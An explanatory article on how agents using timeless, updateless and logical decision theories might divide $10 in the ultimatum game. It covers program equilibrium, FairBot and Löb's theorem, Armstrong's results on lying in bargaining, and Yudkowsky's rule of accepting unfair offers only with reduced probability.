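# How timeless decision theory agents should divide a surplus: bargaining and the ultimatum game

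## The problem: two agents who can predict each other and $10 to divide

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game in which an experimenter gives two players $10 to divide. One player, the Proposer, offers part of the money to the other, the Responder. In the version used here, the offer is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $9. If the Responder accepts, the Proposer keeps the rest, but if the Responder refuses, both get nothing. They play only once and cannot haggle.

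The $10 is a surplus, meaning value that exists only if the two parties agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game*, an encyclopedia-style page last updated in August 2016, gives an example from ordinary trade: a used car worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the price determines how they divide the $3,000 surplus. A buyer who credibly won't go above $5,300 is offering the seller at most $300 of it, and is in effect a Proposer offering $1 out of $10.

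The standard answer to how low an offer a rational Responder should accept rests on causal decision theory (CDT). According to CDT, an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences, given what it already knows. By the Responder's turn, the Proposer has already made the offer, and refusing cannot raise it. Accepting $1 leaves the Responder a dollar richer than refusing, so a CDT Responder accepts, and a Proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $9.

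People mostly don't play this way. In one set of experimental results that Yudkowsky cites, Responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. On the CDT analysis, all those refusals are mistakes. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks CDT may be wrong instead, and began working on a replacement before 2009.

### Timeless decision theory

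The replacement is timeless decision theory (TDT), under which an agent should choose as if it were fixing its algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs or someone predicts it. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, motivates this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the Mars display knows what the Venus display shows, although no signal has passed between them, because both devices perform the same computation. Yudkowsky argues that an agent whose algorithm runs in two places should likewise think of its decision as determining the output in both.

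The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Suppose each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent defects because doing so gets it one more point whatever the other player does (6 instead of 5, or 1 instead of 0). Two CDT agents therefore get 1 point each.

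When two TDT agents play and each knows the other is a TDT agent, they face the same problem with the same algorithm, so each expects the other to do whatever it does. The only possible outcomes are then 5 each or 1 each, so both cooperate. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, presents this as a formal version of what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that rational players in the same position will reach the same answer and should choose with that in mind.

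The solution here depends almost entirely on symmetry. Each agent can assume the other will choose the same policy it does, so neither has to work out how the other would respond to different policies.

### Where the theory ran out

Yudkowsky (2009) acknowledged this limit from the start, writing in a July blog post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, that TDT works only when the other agent's decision is a function of one argument, one's own choice in the case at hand.

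Sometimes such a function is part of the set-up. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a selfish driver who is very good at reading faces finds a traveller dying in the desert, and will give a lift only to someone who will pay $100 on reaching town. A CDT agent can't get the lift, because it would have no reason to pay once in town and the driver can tell. For a TDT agent, the driver's behaviour is a simple function of the agent's own. The agent lives if it pays and dies if it doesn't, so it pays. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the function comes from the symmetry between the players.

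If the other player will cooperate no matter what, an agent can get 6 by defecting. So a careful agent wants to cooperate only with someone whose cooperation depends on its own, and a careful opponent wants the same. Suppose your rule is *f* and mine is *g*. In the easy cases your act is *f*(*x*), where *x* is my act, and I pick the *x* that gives me the best outcome. In the hard case your rule takes my whole rule as its input, and mine takes yours. To evaluate *g*(*f*) I need to know what *f* does, which depends on *g*, which depends on *f*. Yudkowsky called this an "infinite regress of conditionality" and said he did not know how to resolve it in general, "except in the special case of predictable symmetry".

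The ultimatum game falls outside that special case. The Proposer chooses an amount to offer and the Responder accepts or refuses it, so the Responder has no option that corresponds to offering $1. Each agent also wants the other to adapt to its choice. Refusing low offers helps the Responder only if the Proposer predicts the refusal and offers more, and insisting on $1 helps the Proposer only if the Responder predicts this and accepts.

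The division problem in the post comes from the economist Robin Hanson and has ten selfish agents dividing a pie by majority vote. The post doesn't mention $10 or the ultimatum game. Suppose six of the agents agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six can then offer the four who got nothing an eighth each, which leaves a quarter each for the two defectors. All six members of the new majority gain. But now two of the agents with an eighth can team up with the four who currently have nothing, at a sixth each. This cycle never ends, because for every majority and every division, some other majority can do better. A commenter pointed out that cooperative game theorists already called this an empty core, and added that nobody seemed to have a really good solution.

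The worked $10 example is on the *Ultimatum Game* page, which Yudkowsky edited for Arbital, a now-closed site for explanatory articles, and which is now in the wiki of the forum LessWrong. The closest thing in the discussion is another comment, which proposed reducing the ten agents to two, with no pie for anyone until both agree. The reply called this the Nash bargaining game, the standard model of two parties who must agree on a division, but objected that it oversimplified Hanson's puzzle, which needs the voting. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and its comments don't include a $10 split either, and the 2010 paper's table of contents lists no section on bargaining.

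The bargaining problem did come up in 2009, though, in a comment on the July post. Vladimir Slepnev suggested that asymmetric cases are hard because dividing utility fairly is hard, and that the self-reference is manageable. He thought that if the agents had a division procedure everyone accepted as fair, a trick with self-referring programs would handle the rest of the problem. This seems a good diagnosis for the $10, since little regress remains if both agents already agree on $5 each.

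Wei Dai, who devised the updateless approach described below with Vladimir Nesov, approached the problem differently in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Suppose Omega, the honest and almost infallible predictor in these thought experiments, builds two TDT programs and invites you to submit a third program. Two of the three will play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. Omega's programs can read your program's code but don't know whether it is their opponent. You submit a CDT program. Each TDT program works out that it has an even chance of facing its twin, which will make the same choice, or the CDT program, which will defect. Cooperating is worth (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 on average and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates. If your CDT program gets to play, it gets 6, whereas a TDT program in its place would have got 5.

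Yudkowsky replied that TDT wasn't built for this kind of problem, because the other programs were responding to how your program's decision depends on theirs. He then asked what would happen if the TDT programs resolved to defect whenever somebody submitted a CDT program, to remove the temptation to submit one. He also listed as an open problem which side gets to fix its policy first. By the end of the exchange, Dai had adopted Nesov's word "bargaining" for what remained unsolved among TDT agents.

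### Who gets the $10

On the *Ultimatum Game* page, Yudkowsky works through the pairings using the name logical decision theory (LDT), a later term for the family that includes TDT, updateless decision theory and functional decision theory. He assumes that the two players have common knowledge of each other's algorithms and can predict each other by simulation, proof or more abstract reasoning.

| Proposer | Responder | Responder's share |
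|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | $1 |
| LDT | CDT | $1 |
| CDT | updateless LDT | $9 |
| LDT | LDT | no settled answer |

An LDT Proposer can easily get $9 of the $10 when the Responder uses CDT. In one version of LDT, the Proposer searches for proofs. It first looks for an action that provably gets it $10 and finds none. It then looks for one that provably gets it $9, proves that the Responder will accept $1, and offers $1.

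When the roles are reversed, the LDT Responder gets $9 and the CDT Proposer gets $1. The Proposer simulates the Responder facing each offer from $1 to $9 and finds that it refuses everything below $9. The Proposer treats this refusal as a perverse but predictable part of its environment. It would get $1 by offering $9 and nothing by offering less, so it offers $9. The Responder chose which offers to refuse by comparing policies. A policy is a list of nine answers, accept or refuse for each possible offer, so there are 512 policies. A CDT Proposer always makes the lowest offer that the Responder would accept, so the Responder does best with the policy whose lowest accepted offer is $9.

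Both lopsided results come from one player treating the other's behaviour as fixed. The $9 result also depends on the Proposer knowing that the Responder is an LDT agent. A CDT Proposer that mistook the Responder for another CDT agent would offer $1, and the LDT Responder would follow its policy and reject the offer.

### Refusing an offer already seen

That last refusal looks odd, because the Responder gets nothing by turning down a dollar it has already been offered. To refuse anyway, the agent has to be updateless, meaning that it chooses the policy that was best before it observed the offer and keeps to it afterwards.

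The TDT of 2009 didn't work like this. Its formula tells an agent to choose the *action* with the highest expected utility, calculated with probabilities that already take in everything the agent has seen. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* has the later formula, which can be written

Q(*s*) = [argmax over π of Σ U(*o*) · P(Q = π ▷ *o*)](*s*)

Here Q is the agent's algorithm, *s* is what it observes, π is a policy, U(*o*) is the utility of an outcome *o*, and the last term is the probability of *o* supposing that Q logically outputs π. The agent uses *s* only at the end, to look up what its chosen policy prescribes. When it sees a $1 offer, it looks up the policy's response to $1 and doesn't reconsider which policy was best.

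Yudkowsky knew about the gap when he wrote a July 2009 post describing a problem now usually called counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a fair coin. On tails, it pays you $1,000,000 if it predicted that you would hand over $1,000 on heads. The coin comes up heads, and Omega asks for the $1,000. Yudkowsky held that the only consistent answer is to pay, but admitted that he had no general theory that gave that answer. A TDT agent has already updated on the coin landing heads, so it gives no weight to the million it could have won on tails.

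The ultimatum game differs somewhat from Parfit's hitchhiker. A TDT agent pays Parfit's driver after reaching town because it still reasons that a refusal would have meant no lift. By the same logic, it might see that a habit of refusing $1 would have brought a different offer. But which offer depends on how it would have answered the other eight, and a theory that picks one action for one situation can't choose all nine answers together. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* makes roughly this distinction. TDT suits problems where the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the observations it actually receives, while updateless theories also cover problems where the payoff depends on what it would have done given other observations. The ultimatum game is the second kind of problem when the Proposer simulates all nine offers.

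### Two agents, neither of them first

If both players are updateless LDT agents, both can use the strategy that won $9. If the Responder's policy is to reject any offer below $9 and the Proposer adapts to it, the Responder gets $9. If the Proposer's policy is to offer $1 whatever the Responder's policy is, and the Responder adapts, the Responder gets $1. If both hold firm, neither gets anything. If each waits to see the other's policy before choosing its own, they face the 2009 regress again.

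Each agent would like to be the one who had "already" refused to budge, but the order in which they speak doesn't determine which one that is. The Proposer speaks first, but only after predicting the Responder, who has in turn predicted the Proposer. Dai noticed in the 2009 comments that agents like these need some *logical* order of decisions, and suggested that it might depend on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then A has to take B's decision as given, so B has in effect moved first. Awkwardly, this means the agent with less computing power may do better. Yudkowsky objected that extra computing power should never hurt a rational agent, which can always choose to use less. If both players want to move logically first, he wrote, that "argues strongly that neither one will".

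In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, a player would much rather go second, as other commenters pointed out and Dai agreed. But in the $10 game whoever commits first has the advantage, and the *Ultimatum Game* page describes the result as "precommitment warfare". If both agents can rewrite their own code, a Proposer who would offer $9 on seeing the Responder rewrite itself to accept only $9 gives the Responder a reason to do so. The Proposer should therefore not give in to such a rewrite. By the same reasoning, the Responder should not give in to a Proposer who rewrites itself to offer only $1, and LDT as it stood did not favour either agent.

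Yudkowsky informally proposed that the Responder accept unfair offers only some of the time. He wrote that nobody had derived a formal solution from scratch in any plausible system.

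## What reading the other's source code settles, and what it leaves open

The regress of 2009 has a simple way out when the players are computer programs, because one program can read another's source code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used this to turn any ordinary game into a new one. Instead of choosing an act, each player submits a program that reads everyone's programs and outputs an act. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

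For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz has both players submit a program that compares its source code with the other player's, then cooperates if they are identical and defects if they aren't. With the payoffs used earlier, both players get 5. A player who submits a different program faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither program has to predict the other, so there is no regress.

The same method works in any finite game. A player's threat point is the most it can get when everyone else tries to minimize its payoff. Players can sustain any feasible outcome (one they can produce by choosing, perhaps randomly, among their acts) that gives each of them at least its threat point. They all submit the same program, which plays its owner's part in that outcome if all the texts match. If only one player's text differs, the program helps hold that player to its threat point, so nobody gains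 by submitting something else. Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible ones that give every player at least its threat point. Game theorists already had similar "folk theorems" for repeated games, where players can punish a cheat in the next round. Programs can punish a deviation in the same round because they can read it in the text.

Vladimir Slepnev's *Re-formalizing PD* (2009) describes a more tolerant program. It starts with a fixed block of code, PREFIX, which checks whether the opponent's program starts with the same block. If it does, PREFIX returns "cooperate" and nothing below it runs. Otherwise, the code below it runs. Two programs with the same PREFIX therefore cooperate even if the rest of their code differs. The check uses the self-referring trick that Slepnev mentioned in his comment under *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't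 Solve*, which is to write a quine, a program that can reproduce its own text. According to one reply in the discussion, the programmers needn't talk beforehand, since they could all pick the alphabetically first PREFIX that the programming language allows.

Entrants in real tournaments have tried cruder versions. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalled a contest in which many programs looked for a string that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you", and cooperated if they found it. Filan didn't think this quite made sense, but thought such hacks could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation.

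A commenter on Slepnev's post objected that this is no longer the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a trusted third party has to guarantee that the code on display is the code that will run. Slepnev agreed that it was a different game. All the results below also depend on this guarantee, which is a large assumption.

Another commenter pointed out that if the programs can randomise, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes an ultimatum game. Suppose my program cooperates half the time and insists that yours always cooperate. On average I get 5.5 and you get 2.5, which still beats the 1 you would get if we both defected. You would still gain if I cooperated only slightly more than one time in five. One reply suggested writing the symmetric deal into PREFIX. But someone answered that they were still "perplexed by the fairness part", because what counts as an equal share depends on each player's preferences.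 This supports Slepnev's diagnosis that the hard part is fair division.

### FairBot

Requiring an exact copy is very restrictive. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call the copy-checking program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and trace it to work by J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee in the 1980s. Two CliqueBots defect against each other even if they differ only in how they encode programs. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but two programs that both do this will simulate each other forever.

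Barasz and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky and Patrick LaVictoire, developed another approach at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in 2013. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can express statements about what programs do. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

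When two FairBots meet, both cooperate if both find proofs, and both defect if neither does. Each outcome seems consistent, and Löb's theorem, from 1955, decides between them. By this theorem, if a formal system that includes PA can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. The system can therefore prove that sentence only for statements it can already prove, which is surprising because one would expect a sound system to prove it for any S.

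Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument inside PA has five steps:

1. From the code of the two programs, if there is a proof of B then A is true, and if there is a proof of A then B is true.
2. So if there are proofs of both A and B, then both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" can easily be turned into a proof of A and a proof of B.
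4. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each search therefore succeeds, and both programs cooperate. The proof doesn't require the two FairBots to have the same text, so they can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, even use different axioms. A version that checks only proofs up to some length also works if the limit is high enough. The proof is Slepnev's, and his *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) poses a closely related one as a puzzle.

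The outcome depends on which rule the programmers choose. Suppose that each program instead defects if it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same five steps then prove that both defect. In both cases, Löb's theorem leads the programs to take the action they were written to take on finding a proof, so the two FairBots cooperate because their programmers had them look for a proof of cooperation.

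FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, even though it would get a higher payoff, 6, by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. For that second proof, PrudentBot uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

### Every split is an equilibrium

Even when the players can't read each other's source code, the ultimatum game has an equilibrium at every split. Suppose the Proposer offers $7 and the Responder's policy is to refuse anything less. The Proposer would get nothing if it offered less, and would keep less if it offered more. The Responder can't gain by changing its policy, because the offer is $7 regardless. Since neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, this is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for every offer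 from $1 to $9.

Game theorists usually discard most of these equilibria using Reinhard Selten's test, subgame perfection. It requires a strategy to be the best choice at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Any policy that refuses an offer fails, because accepting pays more once the offer arrives. This leaves only the equilibrium with a $1 offer, as with two CDT players.

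When the programs can read each other's code, the other splits become equilibria again. The owners choose their programs once, before any offer. A program that refuses everything below $7 will still refuse an offer of $1, because its owner can't reconsider, and the Proposer's program can read this in the code. So for each x from 1 to 9, a Responder program that refuses anything below $x and a Proposer program that offers $x form a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz's folk theorem gives the same nine splits, because each split gives both players at least their threat point. The Responder's threat point is $1, since the Proposer can't offer less and the Responder can always accept. The Proposer's is zero, since the Responder can refuse everything.

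Programs like FairBot can also reach any of the nine. Suppose the Proposer's program offers $x if it can prove that the Responder's program will accept $x, and otherwise offers $1. Suppose the Responder's program accepts $x if it can prove that the Proposer's program will offer $x, and otherwise refuses everything. The five steps still hold with "offers $x" and "accepts $x" in place of A and B, so the programs agree on $x even if their owners wrote the code very differently. Neither owner can do better by switching to another program.

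The owners still have to write in the same x. Suppose x is 3 in the Proposer's program and 7 in the Responder's. The Proposer's program never offers $7, so the Responder's never finds a proof that it will, and both players get nothing. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop version of the FairBot paper by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, criticises CliqueBot for needing prior coordination beyond the exchange of source code. FairBot mostly removes that need in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious deal to look for. With $10 there are nine possible deals, so the owners have to coordinate again.

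Barasz and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of open problems. They write that programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining game, but give no insight into how to resolve it. They also list the problem of how three agents who can read each other's code would agree to divide a prize by majority vote, which is Hanson's pie with fewer people. They are cautious about applying their theorems to reasoning agents in general, and answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

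That caution applies even more to splitting the $10. Existing proofs show what particular programs do once somebody has written them. The claim that two rational agents would both write 5 into their programs rests on an informal argument from symmetry, and the ultimatum game isn't symmetric.

A later post, *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, extends programs of this type to arbitrary games. Its main positive result starts from an equilibrium of the ordinary game and a deal that is better for everyone. Each program plays its part in the deal if it can prove that the others will play theirs, and otherwise plays its part in the original equilibrium. By Löb's theorem, they all carry out the deal. This is useful when the original equilibrium leaves everyone worse off than they could be, as mutual defection does. But the nine splits of the $10 are all on the Pareto frontier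 already, meaning that neither player can gain unless the other loses, so no split is better for both. The post also includes a three-player game similar to Hanson's pie, with pirates and gold coins, and readable code doesn't produce a stable division there either.

### Two programs that both look for $9 first

Instead of choosing a modest x, either owner might write a program that tries for the best deal first. Suppose the Proposer's program looks for a proof that the Responder's program will accept $1, and offers $1 if it finds one. The Responder's program looks for a proof that the Proposer's program will offer $9, and refuses anything less if it finds one. If a program's search fails, it uses the fallback its owner chose.

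Both searches fail with each of the following pairs of fall-backs, so the fall-backs determine the result.

| Proposer's fall-back | Responder's fall-back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offer $5 | Accept $5 or more | $5 each |
| Offer $9 | Accept anything | Responder gets $9 |
| Offer $1 | Refuse anything below $9 | Nothing for either |

In the case where the Responder gets $9, its program would have accepted $1, but the Proposer's program offers $9 because it can't prove this. The Responder's program accepts $1 only if its own search fails, and PA can't prove that a search through all of PA's proofs fails. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that even one sentence has no proof would also prove that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency.

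The Proposer's owner can get round this with PrudentBot's trick, but only while the Proposer's axioms are stronger than the Responder's. If the Proposer searches for proofs in PA+1, which includes the consistency of PA, it can prove that the Responder's search fails, so it offers $1 and keeps $9. If the Responder's owner then switches to PA+1 as well, neither program can prove that the other's search fails, and the Responder gets $9 again. The owners could continue in the same way with PA+2 and PA+3. This closely resembles the 2009 question of which agent decides logically first, except that the agents now compete over axioms.

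### Programs that run each other

Proof searches are far too slow to be practical, and some later work returns to simulation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) avoids the endless loop by adding a little randomness. Its program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but each has the same small chance of stopping the chain. If that chance is 5%, the chain is 20 levels long on average. The program at the bottom cooperates and each one above copies the one below, so both players cooperate.

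Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The paper generalises the idea to other two-player games by turning a strategy for the repeated game into a program for the one-shot game, and proves that the program inherits the strategy's properties. This covers the $10 game, because the players don't need to have the same options. But the program also inherits the strategy's demand, whether that is to hold out for $5 or for $8.

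Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that Oesterheld's programs reach only a limited range of equilibria in two-player games, and construct more general programs. Simulation-based programs treat any two opponents that act alike in the same way, so a stray comment in the code can't prevent a deal as it would with CliqueBot. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for simulation-based programs that share a source of random numbers. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation can't reach every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's text comparison can. The folk theorem covers asymmetric games, but it supports a $3 offer just as well as a $7 one.

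For dividing the $10, work on robustness has therefore produced more reliable ways to reach whichever split the owners had in mind. If they had different splits in mind, the known guarantees are small. Even if the programs can renegotiate after a clash, *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) proves only that each player gets at least its worst efficient outcome, which here is $1.

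## Yudkowsky's rule: accept unfair offers, but not always

If the two players have different splits in mind, they could let a fixed procedure choose for them. Each player reports how much they value every possible outcome, and the procedure uses the reports to pick one. Ideally it would always pick an outcome on the Pareto frontier, since any other outcome wastes value. But Stuart Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* proves that any procedure that does this and gives symmetric answers to symmetric problems will sometimes reward lying.

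The proof compares two games between players X and Y. Each pair of numbers lists X's utility first, and the procedure may choose a lottery between options. In the first game, the options are worth (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). If both players are honest, they get 0.95 each. Suppose instead that Y claims the (0.95, 0.95) option is worth only 0.4 to it. The reported frontier then consists of two line segments, one from (0, 1) to (0.95, 0.4) and one from there to (1, 0). At any point on the first segment before (0.95, 0.4), Y's true expected utility is more than 0.95, so Y gains by lying. A procedure that doesn't reward this lie must therefore choose a point on the second segment.

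In the second game, the options are worth (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (1, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), and honest players get 0.55 each. This time X lies, reporting (0.4, 0.6) as (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) as (0.95, 0.4). The reports match those in the first game after Y's lie, so the procedure must choose the same point on the second line. X's real utility there is at least 0.6, so X gains by lying. Whichever point the procedure chooses, one of the two lies therefore benefits the player who tells it.

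The liar has to know the other player's utilities and be believed. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, shows that under the best-known bargaining solutions, by reporting that every other outcome is bad enough, such a liar can get any outcome that both players prefer to no deal. For example, a Responder could claim that any offer below $9 would be far worse for it than no deal, and an honest Proposer would end up with $1. If both players lie like this, they usually get nothing.

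Leaving the frontier isn't enough to make honesty safe. *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong's follow-up, extends the result to all bargaining solutions. A liar can choose any outcome that the solution could produce for some possible partner. Picking a player at random and letting it decide everything does make honesty safe, but in the first game above, it gives each player 0.5 on average instead of 0.95.

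Players splitting $10 can also lie about what they consider fair. Yudkowsky responded to Armstrong's proof by accepting outcomes off the Pareto frontier, but as close to it as possible.

### Worse for both

The idea came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2013) explains it in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, using a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that can read each other's code. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each agent gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

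Suppose the other agent will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if you always cooperate. That gives (9, 14), which is slightly better for you than (8, 8). Yudkowsky considers it obvious that you should refuse, because if you accept, agents who can read your code will always offer you this deal instead of (12, 12).

But the other agent may honestly believe that (11, 13) is fair. (The 13 is slightly too high for this game, where an agent who leaves you 11 can get at most 12⅔, but that doesn't affect the argument.) If you accept, you reward other agents for having self-serving ideas of fairness. If you both insist, you get 8 each. Yudkowsky suggests settling for something like (10, 11). The other agent gets less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing with you, so it gains nothing by holding out. By its standard, you were due 11 and got only 10, so it hasn't rewarded you for holding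 out either.

The general principle is to accept less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than you think it should. This makes your policy unexploitable, because nobody gains by offering you less than your fair point. An agent could list the deals it would accept, starting at its own fair point and getting worse for both sides: (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98) and so on, stopping well before the no-deal outcome. If the other agent does the same and neither has an extreme idea of fairness, they should be able to reach a compromise that both accept.

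The other side must end up worse off even after counting its other opportunities. Selling a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't penalize them if they can buy the other half elsewhere on the same terms.

Yudkowsky assumes the fair point throughout. The workshop's whiteboard definition starts by supposing a "magical" definition of a fair outcome, and he hoped that knowing how to use such a definition might suggest what it should be.

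### The rule for $10

In the ultimatum game, the two shares of every accepted offer add up to $10, so there is no deal like (10, 11) to settle for. The Responder can make an unfair offer worse for the Proposer only by refusing it some of the time. Yudkowsky therefore applies the principle by having the Responder accept unfair offers with a probability below 1.

Suppose the Responder thinks $5 each is fair and the Proposer offers *x* dollars, where *x* is less than 5. If the Responder accepts with probability *p*, the Proposer gets *p*(10 − *x*) on average. A fair offer would have got it $5, so the offer doesn't pay if

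*p* < 5/(10 − *x*)

The Responder accepts with a probability just under this limit, and always accepts $5 or more. To get "just under", Yudkowsky raises the fraction to the power 1.01, which lowers it very slightly. The average results are:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer gets | Responder gets | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
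| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 | $2.88 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 | $4.48 |

The Responder bears almost all of the loss, so the rule would be a weak punishment. Yudkowsky's online novel *planecrash* makes the same point in a lesson where children divide twelve sweets and learn to accept a 7:5 split with a probability slightly below 6/7. The rule isn't retaliation, because a low offer "could be an honest mistake". *Probabilistic Negotiation* retells the lesson with $10.

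If the Responder accepted an offer of *x* dollars with probability exactly 5/(10 − *x*), the Proposer would get $5 on average whatever it offered. It would have no reason to offer $5 instead of $1, even though offering $1 would cut the Responder's average from $5 to 56 cents. If the Responder accepts unfair offers slightly less often than this, offering $5 earns the Proposer more on average than any other offer, even if only by a cent or two.

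A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that this rule can't get a higher offer out of a rational Proposer than flatly refusing everything below $5 would. That is true if the Proposer knows the policy and only wants money, but the rule helps when the Proposer sincerely thinks a different split is fair. If the Responder thinks $5 is fair and the Proposer thinks $4.99 is, flat refusal leaves both with nothing because of a one-cent disagreement.

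Another commenter asked why the Responder should stop at half, and suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share it is offered. The Proposer's best reply is to offer two-thirds of the money. The Responder would then accept only four times in nine and get $2.96 on average, less than the $5 it gets under Yudkowsky's rule. A better-designed acceptance curve could get the Responder more than half from a CDT Proposer, but a Proposer with a fair point of its own can use Yudkowsky's rule against the Responder.

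Suppose a Responder accepts nothing below $9, and the Proposer thinks $5 each is fair. If the Proposer offers $9 with probability just under 5/9, or about 55%, and otherwise makes an offer the Responder will refuse, the Responder averages just under $5, less than it would have got by asking for $5. The Proposer averages about 55 cents, the same as the Responder did after a $1 offer. Yudkowsky also mentions simply offering $5, or offering $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, which gives the Responder at most $5 on average even if it accepts both. He makes an exception for nature, since a farmer shouldn't reject a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

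All of this depends on the other side knowing the probabilities and trusting the dice. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried this at work, telling the boss in advance that an average performance rating would mean a 90% chance of staying. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed, but the boss didn't see the roll. Whether the boss sees the roll matters because a Responder that isn't updateless would rather take a $4 offer than roll.

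### Soft Responders and human ones

A penalty of a cent or two is enough only if the Proposer knows which Responder it faces. Some Responders may be "doves", who accept low offers more often. In Yudkowsky's example, ordinary Responders accept $3 offers 70% of the time, which gives the Proposer $4.90 on average, while doves accept them 90% of the time, which gives it $6.30. If more than 1 in 14 Responders are doves, offering $3 earns the Proposer more on average than the $5 it would get from a fair offer. With the slightly higher acceptance probabilities in the table above, about 1 dove in 78 Responders would be enough. So when there are doves in the population, the other Responders have to refuse low offers more often to make them unprofitable.

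People do refuse more often. The next table gives the Proposer's average takings, with acceptance rates in brackets. The last column covers people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether someone stops to question a tempting wrong answer. Yudkowsky read those rates off a graph.

| Offer | Under the rule | All subjects | High scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5.00 (100%) | $4.80 (96%) | $4.95 (99%) |
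| $4 | $4.99 (83%) | $4.74 (79%) | $5.52 (92%) |
| $3 | $4.98 (71%) | $3.15 (45%) | $3.57 (51%) |
| $2 | $4.98 (62%) | $2.16 (27%) | $2.64 (33%) |
| $1 | $4.97 (55%) | $1.80 (20%) | $2.34 (26%) |

People reject offers below $4 much more often than the rule would. Yudkowsky suggests that they may be accepting just often enough for the Proposer to earn, on average, about what it offered them, which fits the $3 and $2 rows well. He thinks the presence of doves could make this sensible, and the data are consistent with this. If ordinary Responders accept $3 offers only 45% of the time, doves would have to make up almost three-fifths of the population before a Proposer earned more by offering $3 than $5. The high scorers, though, can be exploited at $4, because a Proposer makes 57 cents more by offering them $4 than $5.

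Yudkowsky also cites a finding by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher that people accept $2 far more often when they know that the experimenter didn't allow a higher offer. He takes this as a sign that Responders care about what the Proposer could have chosen, as LDT agents would, and don't simply dislike unequal outcomes. But dislike of inequality seems to matter in some places. In experiments in Papua New Guinea described in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, Responders commonly rejected offers of more than half, which Yudkowsky's rule would always accept.

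### Armstrong's alternative

Armstrong proposed a less wasteful scheme in the comments on the 2013 post. Each player names the division it considers fair, and each gets what the *other* player thought fair for it. If the Proposer thinks 6:4 is fair and the Responder thinks 5:5 is, the Proposer gets $5, the Responder gets $4, and they lose $1. When the Proposer offers $4 under Yudkowsky's rule, they get about $5 and $3.33 on average. Neither player can gain by exaggerating its own fair share, because the division it names affects only what the other gets.

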